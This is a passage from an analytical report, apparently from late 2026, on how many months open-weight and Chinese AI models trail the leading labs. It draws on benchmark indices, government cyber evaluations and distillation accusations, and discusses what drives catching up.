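| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 (154.74–159.70) | 5.2 | 4 to 11 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 (155.17–159.63) | 5.4 | 0 to 8 months |
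| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 (154.56–158.28) | 6.1 | 3 to 10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 (154.48–158.27) | 6.3 | 3 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.18 (153.53–157.17) | 7.3 | 1 to 12 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 (153.39–157.75) | 7.3 | 5 to 19 months |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 (150.20–154.01) | 10.5 | 5 to 12 months |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.17 (147.16–151.86) | 12.3 | 9 to 11 months |
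| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.51 (139.71–145.30) | 20.0 | 8 to 20 months |

Almost every lab outside the top three has been within five months of the frontier at some point and close to a year behind at another. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 34 days after the frontier had passed that model's level, but was a year behind by April 2026. Such a lab can therefore look like a frontier developer on one date and well behind a few months later.

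Meta has lost and regained more ground than any other developer. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was 1 point behind the leader. Llama 4, in April 2025, was nearly 12 points behind, and Epoch has no score for any new Meta model in the twelve months after that. When Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, Meta's lag fell from 19 months to less than five. Meta has kept pace since then but has not moved closer. On the September data, it was 6 points behind in April and 7 in August.

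xAI came very close in July 2025 with Grok 4, then had no better scored model for seven months. Those gaps may overstate its lag a little, because Epoch has no scores for some of its models, and for Grok 3 it counts from the date when other companies' software could use the model, about seven weeks after the launch.

The French lab Mistral has gradually fallen behind the frontier. Its Large 2 model was 2.5 points behind the leader in July 2024. Mistral has kept releasing models, but the best of them, from April 2026, scores slightly below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

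The newest arrival is Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in 2025. It released its first two models in July 2026, and the higher-scoring one, Inkling-Small, passed GPT-5's score by a fraction of a point, 11 months after GPT-5 came out. That was a fast start, but the company was still about nine months behind the frontier. In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index. The leaders had scored 53 in September, but a model that small is hardly an attempt at the frontier.

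Departures are harder to see, because a lab that stops competing rarely announces it. At the end of 2023, six developers had a model within 10 points of GPT-4. Two of them, Stability AI and the Chinese lab 01.AI, have no scored model later than March 2024. Epoch chooses which models to test, so a missing score does not prove that a lab has given up. Korinek and Vipra still named 01.AI among the close rivals in November 2024. Inflection AI more clearly left the race, since Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon, which both build models of their own, had a scored model near the frontier in August 2026.

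### After August 2026

If the frontier kept rising at 14 points a year, as in Epoch's trend line, the next leading model would score about 169 in early December, with a 90 per cent range of 165 to 175. To stay in the count, a developer would need to be within 8 points of that, at about 161. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring that high in August. Moonshot would have had to improve by 3.5 points in three months, and Meta by nearly 6. At the bottom of the range, the limit would be about 157, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 just clears.

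Other tests suggest that the same two labs stayed in front. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three behind. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. By 3 December, Anthropic was ahead again on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, where Moonshot lagged by 93 days. At least three developers were therefore within six months of the frontier in early December, and Google, Alibaba, xAI and Meta may have been as well.

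Elon Musk himself has placed xAI outside the leading pair. On 10 November he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, the *International Business Times UK* reported.

On a single demanding job the order can look quite different. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test in which models act as tax advisers. They search a client's records, look for problems the client may have missed and prepare the work. An attempt passes only if it meets a threshold of 95 per cent on the grading rubric. The best results by lab were:

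- Anthropic: 10.8 per cent of attempts, with Claude Sonnet 5.5
- Meta: 6 per cent, with Muse Wonder 1.0
- xAI: 5 per cent, with Grok 4.7
- OpenAI: 4.8 per cent, with GPT-6 Astra
- Google: 3.2 per cent, with Gemini 4 Argon
- DeepSeek: 1.2 per cent, with V4.1 Flash

OpenAI tied for first place on a broad index in September but came fourth here, behind Meta and xAI, which were 6 to 7 points off the lead in August. The differences among these three labs are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's lead is larger, and a firm choosing a model for this kind of work would count only Anthropic at the frontier.

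## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

On most public benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by two to six months. On tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance, the lag is closer to six to ten months. Estimates differ mainly because analysts use different tests, but also because some compare open-weight models with closed ones while others compare Chinese models with American ones.

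### Open-weight models against closed models

Epoch AI has twice used its capability index to estimate the open-weight lag. In October 2025 it reported an average of three months for the period since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026 it reported four months, or six under its stricter matching rule.

Over the same five months, the best open-weight model scored 8 points below the frontier on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This suggests that a four-month lag is at the low end of a reasonable range.

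Raschka measured individual releases instead of a daily average, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. These are the lags on the day the weights became public:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
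| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo's 175-day lag is Amazon's, not that of open-weight models in general, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available with a higher score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The running lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, so Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind Kimi, the best Chinese one.

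The 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 go back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

People who want to run a model on their own computer wait longer for frontier capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### China against the United States

Epoch AI compared the best models from developers based in China and the United States, whether or not the weights were public. It found that the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

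The seven-month gap between countries is more than twice the three-month average gap for open-weight models over nearly the same period. One reason is that the best open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024 came from Meta and the French lab Mistral, and Chinese models were further behind. Epoch also treated two models as equal in the comparison between countries only if their scores were within one point of each other, which is usually stricter than the rule it used for open-weight models.

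By 2025 nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier models were closed, so comparing open models with closed ones gave similar results to comparing Chinese models with American ones. These results could diverge, because Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and Alibaba has offered its largest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the American lead at roughly eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and fitted a common scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 on the scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4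 Pro would solve half the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap may look smaller partly because the tests changed. The DeepSeek evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent, but the GLM-5.2 results include no abstract-reasoning test.

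### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far a single model lags the leaders can range from zero to more than half a year. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model immediately beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding (programming what people see on a web page). Axios reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

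*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) gives K3's lag on two broader indices. The lag on each index is a range, measured as the time since the release of the leading American models just above and just below K3. The table combines these ranges with Raschka's figure and an early result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps private.

| Test or index | Kimi K3's position | Lag |
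|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Level with the closed frontier of 95 days earlier | About 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

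A small part of the difference between the estimates comes from their starting dates. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which Moonshot had scheduled for 27 July, while the other estimates start from the announcement 11 days earlier.

Most of the difference comes from what each index measures. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is very good at both. Epoch's index also draws on mathematics, where K3 is much weaker. Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks also favoured its model. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking or work with very long documents, and they included almost no serious mathematics.

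K3 had therefore caught up in some kinds of programming but was still months behind in mathematics. An index combines such skills into one number, so the lag it shows depends on how much weight each skill gets.

### Public and private tests

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by training on similar tasks or by letting its questions slip into the training data. They can't easily do this with a private benchmark. If developers of open-weight models tune to public benchmarks more than the leaders do, those benchmarks will make the followers look closer than they are.

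In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI committed to its own list of tests before it saw any results and found a lag of eight months. Its list included ARC-AGI-2, which few outsiders have seen, and PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language.

PortBench is most informative beside SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real faults in software:

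| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 34 points behind on the private one. Part of the difference may be because SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to separate these models. A harder test would widen the gap whether or not anyone had seen the questions. Tuning to the public test could also explain the difference, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, shows nearly the same drop as V4 Pro.

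The pattern holds for more than one model. An analysis in spring 2026 measured how long the first open-weight model took to match the first closed model at each score level on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The levels were usually five percentage points apart, and the analysis yielded about 110 lags in all. The best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

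Several biases could make the private figure too large:

- People who run private tests often send them to independent hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the model's developer, and a badly configured host can lower an open-weight model's score.
- Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a step early by luck.
- OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and some ARC-AGI questions have passed through commercial services, either of which may have raised closed models' scores.

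CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the hosting problem does not explain its result.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training on the same kinds of task, so a private test may overstate the ability of a model whose developer concentrates on benchmarks. Tasks that few developers train for are a useful check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported results from a test in which models reason about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

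In November 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers could not train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### The lag in hacking skill

Governments measure the lag in hacking ability separately, because it determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with skills that only closed models now have.

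In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The ends of that range come from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from first access to full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks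 less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

AISI's range describes the period before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest gains in hacking that AISI had ever recorded. The range does not show how soon open-weight models will match those gains.

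Kimi K3 was an early test of that. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The testers also asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the flaws on average.

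By October, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it is six to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch's index. This is near the top of AISI's range for July, which would fit with followers being slow to match the April jump. But the two estimates use different tests, so the comparison is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

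A model six or seven months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates that contained them.

### Models that the leaders have not released

Published lags start from the day the public could first use a leading model, but the developer has the model earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April within a project called Glasswing, and the public got Fable 5, probably a smaller model derived from it, on 9 June.

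Amazon's Ergo lags by 175 days, counting from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as strong as Fable 5 in late February, Anthropic reached Ergo's level 105 days earlier, and the lag is about nine months rather than six.

But followers also have their models before the public does. If Amazon finished training Ergo two months before it released the weights, the real difference between the companies is seven months, not nine. The measured lag is therefore biased only by the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. This probably makes the followers look closer than they are, because the leading American companies appear to do more safety testing before release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that this testing could add about a month to the American lead.

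A secret model that is far ahead of a follower, like a new public release, widens the score gap but does not change the lag. Counting Mythos Preview would therefore not have changed Kimi K3's lag in July. In CAISI's tests on the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best model on general release, and 36 behind Mythos Preview, the best CAISI tested.

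Cloutier and colleagues dispute the idea that any recent narrowing of the gap merely reflects leaders holding more back, because long delays before release are not new. They calculate that even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, only 114 days passed before it released Fable 5, about half of GPT-4's 218. If delays really have shortened, the true lag has fallen by more than the published figures suggest. But two models are too few to establish that, and the leaders may have held back others that outsiders didn't know about.

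### How much the lag matters for real work

Benchmarks are short, tidy tasks with answers that a program can check. Real work is often long, messy and without such answers, so a follower's gap at real work may be larger or smaller than its gap on a benchmark index.

Two findings suggest that the gap is larger. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and largely to the imperfect match between benchmarks and work. K3 also ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests models on practical agent tasks, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

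However, many businesses already use open-weight models for serious work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text, usually words or parts of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026.

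These figures depend a lot on price, so they don't measure how capable the models are. In AISI's tests, on short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Customers looking for cheap models are also more likely to use OpenRouter, and its totals leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

RedMonk's explanation is that customers care whether a model is good enough, not how close it is to the best. It sets the bar for "good enough" at the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025, which it considers far more useful than any earlier models. It judges that open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, but it matters less over time because the bar is fixed and open-weight models have now passed it.

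Followers may also have passed the leaders in some fields. PYMNTS reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark in November. A firm that needs a model only for financial research has no reason to care that Moonshot was 64 days behind on a broad index.

### Narrowing, flat or widening?

The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed from 2023 to January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems. R1 then arrived four months after o1-preview and brought open-weight models within reach of the closed reasoning models. In the spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

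The evidence for the next year or so is mixed, but little of it shows the gap steadily narrowing. By August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was one month longer than its average for 2023 to 2025.

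The choice of test could change the trend here too. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had shrunk steadily since the summer of 2024. But when Dborin averaged the lag across 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm, it had stayed at just under five months throughout. Much of the models' improvement was in coding, so a trend on an index that gives coding a lot of weight may not hold for other skills.

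Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview. In the era of agents, which they date from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it took 4.8 months, until Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

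Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of an era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting from that model gives a much smaller improvement on 8.5 months. The method also measures how quickly followers reach the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released something better.

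Their explanation for why the gap changes is more persuasive. A leading lab finds a new approach and pulls ahead, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. On this view, the gap was small in January 2025 because DeepSeek had just copied the reasoning approach, and it grew again as the leaders built on that approach.

There are signs that the gap has narrowed again since the spring of 2026. AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell by two or three months compared with 2025, CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months to six, and Moonshot's lag at release on Raschka's measure fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November. However, CAISI changed its tests between its two estimates, AISI took its measurements before any open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview, and Raschka's figures come from an index that public benchmarks can influence.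 Together, the three measures suggest that the gap has narrowed by perhaps one or two months, which is too little and too recent to call a trend.

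## What helps followers catch up, and what could widen the lead?

The best followers stay about four to eight months behind the leaders, although most of them have far less computing power. Cheaper computing alone would leave them further back. By the estimates Gundlach and colleagues use, a fixed budget buys nearly four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. A follower that can afford a tenth of the compute behind a leading model would therefore need about 20 months to match its score. If the follower's budget also doubled every year, it would need about 13 months.

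In six months, falling costs shrink a follower's tenfold shortfall to fivefold, or to about three and a half times if its budget is doubling every year. Other explanations have to account for the remaining gap of roughly three to five times. This estimate is rough because the tenfold gap that Epoch AI reports between Anthropic and some Chinese developers is in total spending on compute, not in single training runs, and because followers' benchmark scores may overstate their capabilities.

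Labs caught up with GPT-5 much faster than with GPT-4. If falling costs were the only cause, labs would pass old frontier scores at a fairly steady pace. Larger budgets may explain part of the speedup, but probably not all of it.

### Copied methods and people who change employer

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that copying closes a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both gain equally from the same technique, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold.

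Followers can copy an advance quickly because once one lab has shown that something works, the others know where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 used ten times as much.

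Ho still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortfall. A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a lot for themselves. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others leave universities for the richest labs, which also read DeepSeek's published papers.

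Chinese developers may get more out of sharing than American ones do. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, describes many Chinese labs building openly on their peers' innovations, while the Silicon Valley equivalent is researchers chatting with friends at other companies after work. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert writes that some Chinese companies began building general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get roughly level with the best open models. That speed is the best sign of how much sharing lowers the barrier to entry.

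Copying is a quick route to the second rank because labs in the second rank publish their work. To reach the front by copying, a lab would have to reproduce the next big advance in less than the four months that separated o1-preview from R1, without using the leader's outputs. Otherwise, the leader still has each idea first, and copying only limits how long it stays exclusive.

### Rented chips and downloaded weights

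A new developer needs a great deal of money, but it can rent computing hardware instead of owning a data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.

Chinese developers have used the same market to get access to chips that the United States will not let them import. Patria.cz's *FT: Čínské firmy trénují modely AI v cizině*, a Czech summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run. This offshore training increased after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and could train in China.

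Renting chips helps followers only while they can outbid others for them, and in 2026 the leaders have been buying heavily. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the likeliest cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of AI chips. The clearest case of chips moving from a follower to a leader is xAI, which nearly took the lead in July 2025 but agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the rental market were spreading capability, prices would be falling and new frontier developers that own no chips would be appearing.

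Downloaded weights give newcomers a free starting point. In November 2023, the eight-month-old Chinese company 01.AI topped a leaderboard of open models with a system that used some technology from Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said that the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data, and that building on LLaMA's design was standard practice.

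American developers now borrow from Chinese ones as well. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, discusses Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Moonshot's open Kimi model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs.

A lab that starts from open weights starts as far behind the leaders as those weights are, and it has to add something of its own to get closer. Thinking Machines, for example, was still well behind the frontier in August 2026. So far, open weights have added developers behind the frontier. That would change if a lab that started from someone else's weights took the lead, or even came within three months of it.

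### Distillation: what the accusations say

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning steps, which the leading services usually hide. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a story NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query.

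DeepSeek's R1 and the smaller Qwen models that learned from it show what passes from one model to another. The table gives scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), from the figures that Ho collects:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
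| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model a fraction of its teacher's size keeps the skill at mathematics but loses much of the teacher's scientific ability. A follower that uses distillation will therefore look strongest on narrow tests.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, for some accounts, links to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model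 during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports American controls on chip exports. It argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, and that collecting outputs on this scale takes advanced chips. But its account is specific about methods and numbers, and the American government later made a broader accusation of the same kind.

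The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reached the models through resellers that disguise where requests come from, and through premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

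By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later updates of the two models, but DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5 to build the original R1.

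At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. It is fair to call distillation standard, and Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use on their own models. The dispute is about whose outputs a developer uses and whether it has permission. Apple's agreement with Google, for example, permits Apple to use Google's technology to build its own models.

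### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

Ho thinks the evidence weakly suggests that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so he treats sixfold as the upper limit on distillation's savings. His estimate is about the size of the compute shortfall that falling costs leave unexplained, so distillation alone could explain most of why followers are so close to the leaders. Most people who train such models think it explains much less.

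In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert uses Anthropic's numbers to estimate that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely support one serious experiment, and he expects them to have had a negligible effect on its models.

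That casts some doubt on the American agencies' view that distillation is central, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own models, and Lambert notes that no one knows how much the labs took elsewhere.

The more important argument is that another model's answers cannot replace reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a leading model's skill. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked, so the model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, makes this case and describes distilled data as a way to get a model started, so that it solves some tasks and has successes to learn from. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a developer can skip that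 step, by training one version with reinforcement learning alone. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it worked.

On this account, distillation is mainly a cheaper alternative to hiring experts. American developers pay specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning, a business worth billions of dollars to companies such as Scale and Surge. Chinese developers collect answers from American models instead. Losing access to those models would raise their costs and slow them down but not stop them, because they could hire Chinese experts.

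Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the essay is no more impartial than Anthropic's post. But the essay's technical point is hard to dismiss, and Ho accepts a version of it.

The sharpest disagreement over a single model concerns Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Both could be right, because five weeks is long enough to collect a lot of answers but leaves little time to use them to improve a model.

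Other views fall in between. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A commentary in Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency did not rest on engineering alone, which few dispute. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that secretly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, objects that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skill of Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

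Distillation most likely shortens the start of each catch-up. It helps a lab pick up a new skill quickly, but the lab then has to do its own reinforcement learning to become good at it. Distillation would therefore save followers months when the leaders open up a new field, but not much time once they are established there. Lambert expects distillation's share of the work to keep falling.

### Who can pay for the next model?

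Money could widen the lead, and so could one-off training costs, which give an advantage to the firm with the most users. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer can spread those costs over many markets as well as many people. One model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, and adapting it to each new field costs much less than pre-training.

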